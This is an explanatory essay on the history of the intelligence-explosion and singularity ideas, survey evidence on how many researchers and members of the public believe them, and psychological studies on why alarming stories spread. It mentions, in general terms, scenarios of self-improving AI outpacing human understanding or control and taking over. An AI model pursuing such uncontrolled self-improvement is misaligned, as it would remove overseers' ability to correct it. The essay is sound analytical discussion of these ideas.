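# Why the idea of an intelligence explosion, or singularity, persists despite decades of scepticism

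## What is the intelligence-explosion idea, and what is meant by the singularity?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, so that years of progress take months or less. The singularity is the looser and more popular idea of a point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and people can no longer foresee the future. Many people use the two terms interchangeably. Both lead to superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

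The idea of an intelligence explosion is almost as old as the electronic computer. Critics have called it a myth, a religion and an urban legend, but scientists, companies and much of the public still take it seriously. They disagree partly because "singularity" refers to several different claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### Good's loop

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip us. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of machines designing their own successors.

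The classic statement is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine, in Good's definition, is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (The word has since given way to "superintelligence".) The argument that follows takes only a few steps:

1. People build a machine that beats every person at every kind of intellectual work.
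2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work, so the machine beats people at that too.
3. It designs a machine better than any that people could have designed.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the third step repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

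Steps three and four are now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces their more capable successors. The word "self" can mislead, because Good's machine only has to design another machine, not rewrite its own workings. The loop could also start with a narrower machine than the one in Good's first step, such as a system that was excellent at AI research but poor at poetry.

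History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the concept to Good's 1965 paper, but Good had described the idea at least six years earlier. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design an even better one. He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

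In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. If the step from baby to Newton is much smaller than the step from lizard to baby, there is no reason to expect machines to stop improving at the level of an ordinary person. People who expect an explosion still tend to picture the scale of intelligence in roughly this way.

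### Where the word "singularity" came from

Good never used the word "singularity", as James Barrat points out in a book excerpt on Gizmodo. The term came from mathematics. The function 1/x grows as x shrinks towards zero. It is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but it has no value when x is zero. Mathematicians call a point where a function breaks down like this a singularity. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where density appears to become infinite. That centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary that no light can escape, so nobody outside can see in. The later use of the word drew on both the runaway quantity and the boundary that blocks the view.

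The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in one sentence of *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on the theory of computing and had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. He does not make clear which of the two men used the word, and he does not mention intelligent machines in the sentence. Just before it, he describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. Later writers have often quoted the line as von Neumann's own.

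Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In it he observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

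Vinge, who expected the event between 2005 and 2030, quoted Good and adopted the loop. He argued that when minds greater than ours drive progress, it will speed up and lead to still greater minds, on a still shorter timescale. But only one of the four ways he listed of getting the first such mind was to build an intelligent computer. In the others, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an artificial one.

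Vinge added to Good's idea the claim that we can't foresee what lies beyond the singularity. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had encountered this problem first, because their job was to write concrete stories about what technology might do. They had once been able to place the unknowable future millions of years away, but now it seemed only a few decades off.

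Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, took the word to a wider public in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), which the Kurzweil Library hosts, the singularity is a period and not a point: a time when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is transformed for good. The engine is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so he expected the twenty-first century to bring something like twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (Smooth compounding gives nearer fifteen thousand, which hardly matters to the argument.)

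Kurzweil admits that his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense. A quantity that doubles every ten years is still finite at every date. The change would look like a break in history to people who had not enhanced their own minds, but most people in Kurzweil's future have done so. He expects humans to merge with their technology and regards the resulting civilisation as still human, whereas Good's machines leave people behind.

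### Three claims under one word

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a firm believer in Good's loop, tried to sort out the many meanings that "singularity" had acquired, and found three schools of thought.

The first holds that technical change accelerates because each generation of tools helps to make the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. In its strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, change follows a curve smooth enough for forecasters to predict when advances will arrive. The second, Vinge's, holds that prediction fails beyond a horizon because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do. Similarly, to know which move the chess computer Deep Blue will make, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. You can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so milder forms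 of this claim leave room for some foresight. The third, Good's, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop, which in the strong version becomes a runaway process.

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but Yudkowsky showed that the strong forms conflict. Extending today's trend lines to the end of the century, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, means making predictions that the strong horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that progress will follow the same trends after much faster thinkers have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong loop claim.

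Kurzweil is a leading advocate of acceleration, but he rejects the claim that we cannot see past the singularity. He finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, and describes tiny robots in the bloodstream, virtual reality generated inside the nervous system, and machine intelligence that spreads out from Earth to fill the universe. A strict reading of Vinge would rule out such descriptions. Kurzweil also accepts the self-improvement loop, but where Good expects it to start an explosion, Kurzweil expects it to continue a long-running acceleration after unaided human brains have become too slow to sustain it.

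So an objection to one claim may not affect the others. Showing that Kurzweil's charts are badly drawn does not refute Good's argument, which doesn't use them. And if AI systems did start to speed up AI research, that alone would not show that the future had become unknowable.

### Three questions about the loop

Good's claim has several parts, so people who say they do or do not believe in an intelligence explosion may be answering different questions.

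One question is whether machines can surpass humans at all. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the common answer that no discernible principle prevents an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive. Good was a little more guarded, conceding in 1962 that machines might hit a ceiling and turn out "merely fantastically useful". In that case they would search through information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the music and poetry would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. Vinge also took seriously the possibility that machines would never "wake up", and tried to imagine the world that would result.

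A person can accept that superhuman machines are coming and still expect no explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky compares the self-improvement loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each event sets off, on average, more than one further event. If every improvement leads to 1.1 others of similar size, the fiftieth round produces about 107 improvements for each one in the first. With 0.9 instead of 1.1, the process dies out after a total of only ten improvements for each one that started it, counting the first.

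The last question is how fast and how far the process would go. Even a chain that grows may grow slowly, since fifty rounds take about a year if each lasts a week, but 250 years if each lasts five years. The length of a round depends on what has to be built. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides Good's loop into three. AI systems could improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because a round only requires training new models, while the production loop has the longest because it requires building new factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, two of the loops, or all three, and its pace would depend on which loops it needed.

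The early writers were vague about pace. Good used "explosive" to mean only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he imagined medicine making giant strides every month. Vinge wondered what the world would be like a month or two after the event, or a day or two after. As for how far progress would go, an editor warned in a note printed after Good's 1962 essay that some problems, such as those of psychical research, might remain unsolved for a very long time even with an excellent artificial intelligence.

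### The puzzle

People have long made fun of these ideas. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that readers of newspaper articles kept reinventing a fourth meaning of "singularity". In this meaning, some crazy nerds think that some huge nerd thing is going to happen, and their belief is a "geek religion". In the introduction to Scientific American's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist marvelled that smart people could believe preposterous things, giving the singularity and the resurrection of Jesus as examples.

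Despite being mocked, the idea has gained a more prominent audience. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". His horizon differs from Vinge's, since he went on to tell the audience what to expect. A month later Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* magazine article *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the world has entered a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. That definition requires neither a superintelligence nor a self-improvement loop, so it is much easier to satisfy than Good's or Vinge's.

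A looser meaning may have helped the word "singularity" survive, but it does not explain why Good's original argument still has serious defenders more than sixty years later. Most ideas that educated people laugh at for decades fade or retreat to the fringe, but this one, which began as a mathematician's speculation, has since featured in a lecture to the world's central bankers.

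## How many researchers and members of the public believe it?

Belief in an intelligence explosion has long been a minority view among researchers, though the minority is large. In a 2023 survey, about three in ten of the machine-learning researchers who answered the question thought that an argument much like Good's was probably right. Nearly half thought it was probably wrong, and the rest put the chances at about even. That split had hardly changed since 2016. Public opinion is harder to measure, because a poll about whether AI is moving too fast reveals little about whether people expect machines to improve themselves.

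### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that questions people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. Three times, it has shown some of them a short argument about AI progress. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents answered the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" by choosing one of five bands of probability.

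At ten times the present pace, a decade of progress would take a year, so the argument describes an intelligence explosion without using the term. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each band. The first two columns come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the third comes from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Argument broadly correct? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
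|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17 | 26 | 20 |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25 | 20 | 23 |

In its account of the 2022 results, AI Impacts added up the top three bands and got 54%, compared with 51% in 2016. The same sum for 2023 is 53%. These totals overstate how many researchers believed the argument, because more than a fifth chose the middle band each time, and someone who gives a claim a 50% chance doesn't believe it in the ordinary sense. The share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. The share who leaned against it was 49%, 46% and 47% in the same years.

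These differences are too small to mean much. AI Impacts gives each participant a random selection of its questions, and only 299 people answered this one in 2023, so chance could easily move the 53% by five or six points either way.

It is more surprising that researchers apparently did not change their minds about what would happen after machines surpassed people, even though they came to expect such machines sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and the year by which researchers collectively gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

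The wording also makes the argument fairly easy to accept. Respondents had to judge what would follow if AI did nearly all research, and the claim was only that progress "could" become ten times faster. A researcher who thought AI would never do nearly all research could still answer "quite likely" without contradiction.

AI Impacts asked other participants two blunter questions. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely the world's rate of technological improvement was to rise dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median answers in 2023 were 20% and 80%. It also asked how likely there were to be machines vastly better than humans at all professions within the same periods,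 and the medians were 10% and 60%. All four medians were the same in 2022. In 2016 only the last was different, at 50%.

So the typical respondent expected a great acceleration, but probably over decades. That is a dramatic forecast by most standards, though the change would be considerably slower than Good or Vinge had in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, concluded that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence.

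Researchers remained divided over the argument from 2016 to 2023. Years of exposure to it neither persuaded the field as a whole nor led researchers to abandon it. Any explanation of why it persists has to account for a large group of believers, a larger group of doubters and many people in between, nearly all of whom knew how AI systems work.

### Who answers such surveys?

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. People who already think a lot about superintelligence may have been more likely to reply. But AI Impacts offered every participant $50, which should have attracted some people with no interest in the subject, and Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates.

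Prominent researchers were an exception, as those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. However, AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how people rated the danger. Among all participants, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The figure was 59.0% among those with more than 1,000 citations, although it fell to 48.0% among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field. Such checks work only for traits that a surveyor can look up, such as citations, so they can't show whether people with strong feelings about superintelligence were more likely to open the email.

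Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He pointed out that for some of them respondents had to assume that a machine able to outperform people at everything would eventually be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Dietterich's point applies directly to the two questions about what would happen within two and thirty years. It matters less for the five-band question, in which respondents judge an argument whose condition is stated openly.

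In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its results on human extinction by pointing out that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different wordings. Three produced a median of 5% and the other a median of 10%. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that a single odd question produced the number, but it doesn't address whether the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

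Wording can greatly affect the results of these surveys. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years. They also warn that AI researchers are not necessarily experts in forecasting.

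All this casts doubt on whether exactly 29% of machine-learning researchers believed in an intelligence explosion in 2023. It is much safer to conclude that opinion did not shift greatly between 2016 and 2023, because if similar people answer the same question each time, whatever distorts one year's answers should distort the others in much the same way. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the new ones held similar opinions to the rest.

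### Belief and worry are different things

RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. The team asked one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

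This does not necessarily contradict the AI Impacts results, because somebody can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something nearer. When AI Impacts had participants rate eleven dangers over the next thirty years, the spread of false information most often caused substantial or extreme concern, at 86%. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but they will also agree to other concerns when someone suggests them. Intelligibberish also cites a survey by Severin Field in which 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A person could easily agree with that and still be among the 97% whose greatest worry was something else.

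Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

### Laboratory staff and academics

Surveys of conference authors mix people who build the most advanced AI systems with people who have never worked on one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers closer to the subject. Of the 182 invited, 25 agreed and were interviewed in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe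 and urgent risks from AI.

That result can't be generalised to 80% of AI researchers. The interviewers found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops on related subjects, including self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from an AI safety training programme. People who choose to work on a danger usually think it is serious, whether or not they are right. Field and colleagues did look for contrarians, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus. One author sorted the interviews into themes, and nobody checked the sorting independently.

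The interviews are more useful for showing how the same person can combine worry with doubt. Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But 16 of the 25 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, often because they expected computing power or data to run short. Since 20 named the risk, at least 11 must have both named it and expressed doubt. They evidently took the possibility seriously enough to worry about it without being convinced it would happen.

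Academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff. Most of the laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI systems that automate AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. Everyone at the leading companies reported regular internal discussions of the subject, encouraged by senior staff, but one PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One company researcher conceded that people mock the word "singularity" but thought it a good term because he could not foresee what would follow once something improves itself so quickly.

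The participants offered two explanations for this divide. One is that people in the laboratories have better evidence. A former laboratory researcher recalled that arguments against rapid progress turned out to be false year after year. The other is that the laboratories attract and reward believers. *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter, begins its account of the interviews with this selection effect, noting that people who believe in the technology are more likely to leave a university for an AI company, where the salaries are also enormous. Some sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Both explanations could be true, and 25 interviews can't show how much weight each deserves.

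Belief may also vary by country, though the evidence is little more than anecdote. A professor from China told the interviewers that when he discussed an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people did not think it was possible.

### Did researchers' opinions move in 2026?

The last of the three AI Impacts surveys dates from October 2023. Several signs from 2026 suggest that concern has grown since then, but none comes from a survey that used the same question.

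In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of a "real risk" that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control it, and calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and twenty other researchers published a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Jeong Seung-pil, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, in Korean). Olson (2026) reported on the paper under the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026, according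 to *The Attack Surface*.

These events show that prominent researchers will now publicly support a claim that others recently feared would make them look like cranks. Signatures can't establish what share of researchers agrees, because people choose whether to sign a statement and nobody counts the colleagues who read it and declined.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked 675 researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed. Opinion seems to have shifted, though the two surveys are not directly comparable. The 2023 question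 did not offer stopping as an answer, and it concerned what would make researchers optimistic, which is not quite the same as what they want companies or governments to do. Researchers might also want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs while still thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely.

Researchers' views on the pace of AI have probably shifted since 2023. Belief in an intelligence explosion may well have risen too, but these figures don't measure it.

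### What the public believes

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, October 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

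People have many other reasons to want AI to slow down, so this does not show mass belief in the singularity. Respondents were about as keen for the government to protect the country's workers as to keep AI under control. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the reporters that he worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night, which would not require a machine more intelligent than a competent driver.

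The September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* has the same limitation. It found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

A smaller set of results comes closer to the idea itself. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll, quite possibly the same one, in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Both reports link the result to those warnings, so some respondents may have been repeating a claim that was widely covered in the news that month. A single poll also can't show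 whether the belief will last.

Even these answers don't amount to belief in Good's loop. Someone might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, or that a government will hand control of its missiles to a faulty program, and neither disaster requires a machine that improves itself. Someone else might expect an intelligence explosion and look forward to it, as Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity. The polls show that fear of catastrophe from AI is now an ordinary opinion in the United States, but they don't show how many of the people who hold it have come across the argument that machines could design better machines. The surveys of researchers can't be used to answer that question either.

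## Does the singularity spread the way an urban legend does?

Most people who fear that AI could destroy humanity have probably never read Good's argument, so they must have picked up the fear some other way. The idea of the singularity may spread because it makes a good story. People enjoy repeating alarming stories, and few are more alarming than one in which machines take over the world.

Psychologists have tested several parts of this explanation, though with stories about rats, leeches and hair dye instead of superintelligence. They found that people believe warnings more readily than good news and often remember them better, but the effects are modest and other researchers failed to replicate some of them. The findings also cannot show whether the singularity will happen, because a true warning can spread for the same reasons as a false one.

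### Dennett's comparison

In January 2015 the website Edge published nearly 200 short essays by public intellectuals about machines that think. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about minds and evolution, called his *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* He defined the singularity as the moment when AI "surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world", and thought it had "the earmarks of an urban legend".

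Dennett says the story wins people over first with "a certain scientific plausibility". The listener can't rule it out and thinks it must be possible in principle. Then comes a "deliciously shudder-inducing punch line", that robots would rule us. He jokingly compares it to the claim that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die, which sounds vaguely medical, ends in death and is something hardly anyone can check.

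Next, the story gains "a few illustrious converts". Dennett named the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers, and asked how we could fail to take it seriously when such people do. The last step is to argue that it is prudent to start preparing now, whether the event is ten, a hundred or a thousand years away.

Each part seems likely to help the story spread. Plausibility gets it past the listener's first doubts, and the punch line makes it worth repeating. Famous believers reassure people who can't judge the science for themselves. The appeal to prudence makes the date unimportant, so even a listener who thinks the singularity is very remote has a reason to care.

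A famous convert like Hawking can spread the idea widely. In a television interview on 2 December 2014, which Bishop quotes, he predicted that AI would "take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate". This is the loop Good described, and many viewers must have first heard of it from Hawking, who was one of the most famous scientists alive but worked on black holes, not computers.

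Dennett also called the singularity a "meme". The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, much as living things pass on genes. Memes vary as people retell them, and the versions that people copy most become common. Dawkins's examples include a chain letter that spreads without being true, because it threatens doom to anyone who fails to send it on. True ideas such as Pythagoras's theorem can also be very successful memes, so calling an idea a meme doesn't imply that it is false.

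By "urban legend", folklorists usually mean a story about something that supposedly happened recently, often to a friend of a friend. The singularity is a prediction with a published argument behind it, so it isn't literally an urban legend. Dennett claims only that it appeals to people in the same way.

### Do people prefer alarming stories?

In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) investigated whether urban legends succeed because they seem informative or because they stir up emotion. They concentrated on disgust, partly because earlier researchers had detailed its causes. In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends, most of which were chosen to be revolting. The more a legend disgusted the students, the more willing they were to pass it on, even after the researchers allowed for how interesting, surprising and plausible it was.

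For the second study, the researchers rewrote twelve legends in three versions, each more disgusting than the last. In the mildest version of one, a man notices a bad smell and finds a dead rat in his drink before he tastes it. In the middle version he swallows some of the liquid, and in the strongest he swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read one version of each legend. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to pass the stories on was 0.71 points higher for the strongest versions than for the mildest. They were hardly more willing to pass on the middle versions than the mildest.

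In the third study, the researchers counted how many of ten websites about urban legends listed each of 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with vermin, raised a story's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. This result is valuable because these stories had actually spread, whereas the students only said what they would do.

Heath told Stanford Magazine, in *Legendary Subjects*, that people select legends "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons". His own results suggest that seeming true also matters. In the first study, plausibility predicted willingness to pass on a story slightly better than disgust did (standardised coefficients of 0.34 and 0.27). That fits fairly well with Dennett's view that the singularity needed a plausible beginning as well as a shudder. In the second study, though, the students were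 keenest to pass on the versions they found least plausible, so a strong enough shudder can make up for some implausibility.

But hardly anyone finds superintelligence disgusting. Fear is the emotion that matters for the singularity, and the legends in the first study aroused fear and joy less than any other emotions. Heath and colleagues expected fear and anger to work the same way as disgust, but tested neither.

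### Believing a warning

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, studied something more relevant to the singularity, statements about danger. They proposed that people evolved to believe warnings more readily than promises, for the same reason that engineers make smoke alarms oversensitive. A false alarm is a nuisance, but a missed fire can kill. Our ancestors likewise lost little by avoiding a harmless plant and might have died from eating a poisonous one. With benefits, neither missing a real opportunity nor chasing a false one is consistently the worse mistake.

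To test this, the researchers wrote each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, much as a doctor could say that 5% of patients die from an operation or that 95% survive it. Each volunteer saw only one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. In the first study, 202 people gave the hazard versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In the second, 977 people gave them 4.59 and 4.16. The researchers put the effect at 0.55 and 0.58 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium.

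The finding held up in a much larger group, and no single statement was responsible for it. The effect was four tenths of a point on a seven-point scale, which is too small to turn a disbeliever into a believer. It gives a warning a small advantage over equally well-supported good news, and that advantage might add up as a story passes through many people.

Fessler and colleagues looked for signs of this in existing beliefs. Seven students judged whether each of 220 popular urban legends described a hazard, a benefit or both. They found a hazard in 78% of their judgments and a benefit in only 24%. In a similar exercise with 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62% and 42%. The researchers had expected the imbalance to be greatest where facts can't easily correct a belief, and the distant future is such a subject.

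But these counts can't show that alarming claims are usually false, because the researchers defined urban legends as untrue stories and so excluded true warnings from the sample. A fair test would take a mixture of true and false claims and compare how often the alarming and the comforting ones were true.

The logic of the smoke alarm also explains why Dennett's appeal to prudence is persuasive. If ignoring a true warning would do a hundred times as much harm as heeding a false one, heeding the warning is the better choice whenever it has more than about a 1% chance of being true. This reasoning is often sound, which is why people insure their houses. It works less well if the precautions are themselves expensive, or if there are too many unlikely warnings to heed them all.

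### Trusting the person who warns

People may also think better of someone who warns them. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), participants read pairs of nearly identical descriptions, supposedly by two different people, and chose the author who seemed more competent. For example, one description of an Amazon trek mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers.

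The first study had 111 participants after the researchers removed those who answered too fast to have read the texts. Of these, 73% thought the author who mentioned leeches was more competent, and 69% thought the same of one who warned that installing a program wrongly could damage the hard disk. For a recipe for wildebeest stew, where the only threat was that the meat might turn bitter, the figure was 56%. In a second study with 129 people, the rival text contained something negative but harmless, such as the poverty of the region. The author who mentioned a threat was still preferred, by 71%, 73% and 60%, so the advantage did not come from negativity alone.

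Boyer and Parren compared these results with one third, the share of participants who would have picked the warning if they had chosen at random among three options, including "don't know". Since barely one person in twenty chose "don't know", half would have been a fairer standard. The results for the leeches and the hard disk are well above half, but the 56% for the stew could be chance.

The warning also helped only when readers could compare descriptions. In another study, people who rated one description before seeing any others found it about equally useful with a warning (5.4 out of 7) and without one (5.5). People following a public debate can compare the two sides, so the effect could help those who warn about superintelligence. But their opponents usually discuss the danger and explain why they dismiss it, whereas the rival authors in the experiment never mentioned it. Readers may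 well respond differently to an expert's assurance that there are no leeches than to a description that leaves leeches out. People also thought the authors who gave warnings were more competent but less pleasant.

In *Origins of Sinister Rumors* (2018), Timothy Blaine and Boyer then studied whether people choose to pass on information about threats. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, the researchers wrote eight-sentence descriptions of products such as hair dye and running shoes. Two of the sentences mentioned a danger, two a harmless drawback and four something neutral. A group of 25 people chose the seven sentences most worth passing on, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds. The sentences about dangers were kept most often.

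The threats survived best even when the researchers said the danger was rare or gave it a 2% chance. This is probably the most relevant result for the singularity, because it suggests that people will keep repeating a threat after hearing that it is improbable. A sceptic who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 2% may do little to stop people talking about it. *New Research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes this indifference to likelihood as particularly surprising, since one might expect people to share whatever is most useful.

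People also wanted to hear about threats. When asked if they would like more details, they said yes 63% of the time for an unlikely danger, 38% for a drawback and 34% for a very likely benefit. But when people chose what to pass on, in a version of the experiment that included good news, positive sentences came a close second to threats.

### Later experiments disagree

Several of these effects have proved less reliable than early results suggested. Alberto Acerbi, who studies how culture changes, wondered whether retelling a story differs from clicking a button to share it. In *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022), he ran two experiments and registered their methods and predictions in advance, which makes it harder for a researcher to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

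In the first experiment, 1,080 people, in chains of three, each read a short text and rewrote it from memory for the next person. Details survived better when the text contained a threat than when it didn't. In the second experiment, 1,200 people read the same original texts and said whether they would share them online. Threats made no clear difference to their answers, whether they imagined sharing with friends or anonymously. Negative information did better than neutral information in both experiments.

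Disgust gave no advantage in either experiment, although it had worked so well for Heath. When people imagined sharing anonymously, they preferred the less disgusting text. However, Acerbi used only one story for each kind of content, so a failure may be due to the particular story. His disgusting text blamed a hospital outbreak on contaminated toilets, but the supposedly neutral text, which described the same outbreak spreading by touch, was also unsettling.

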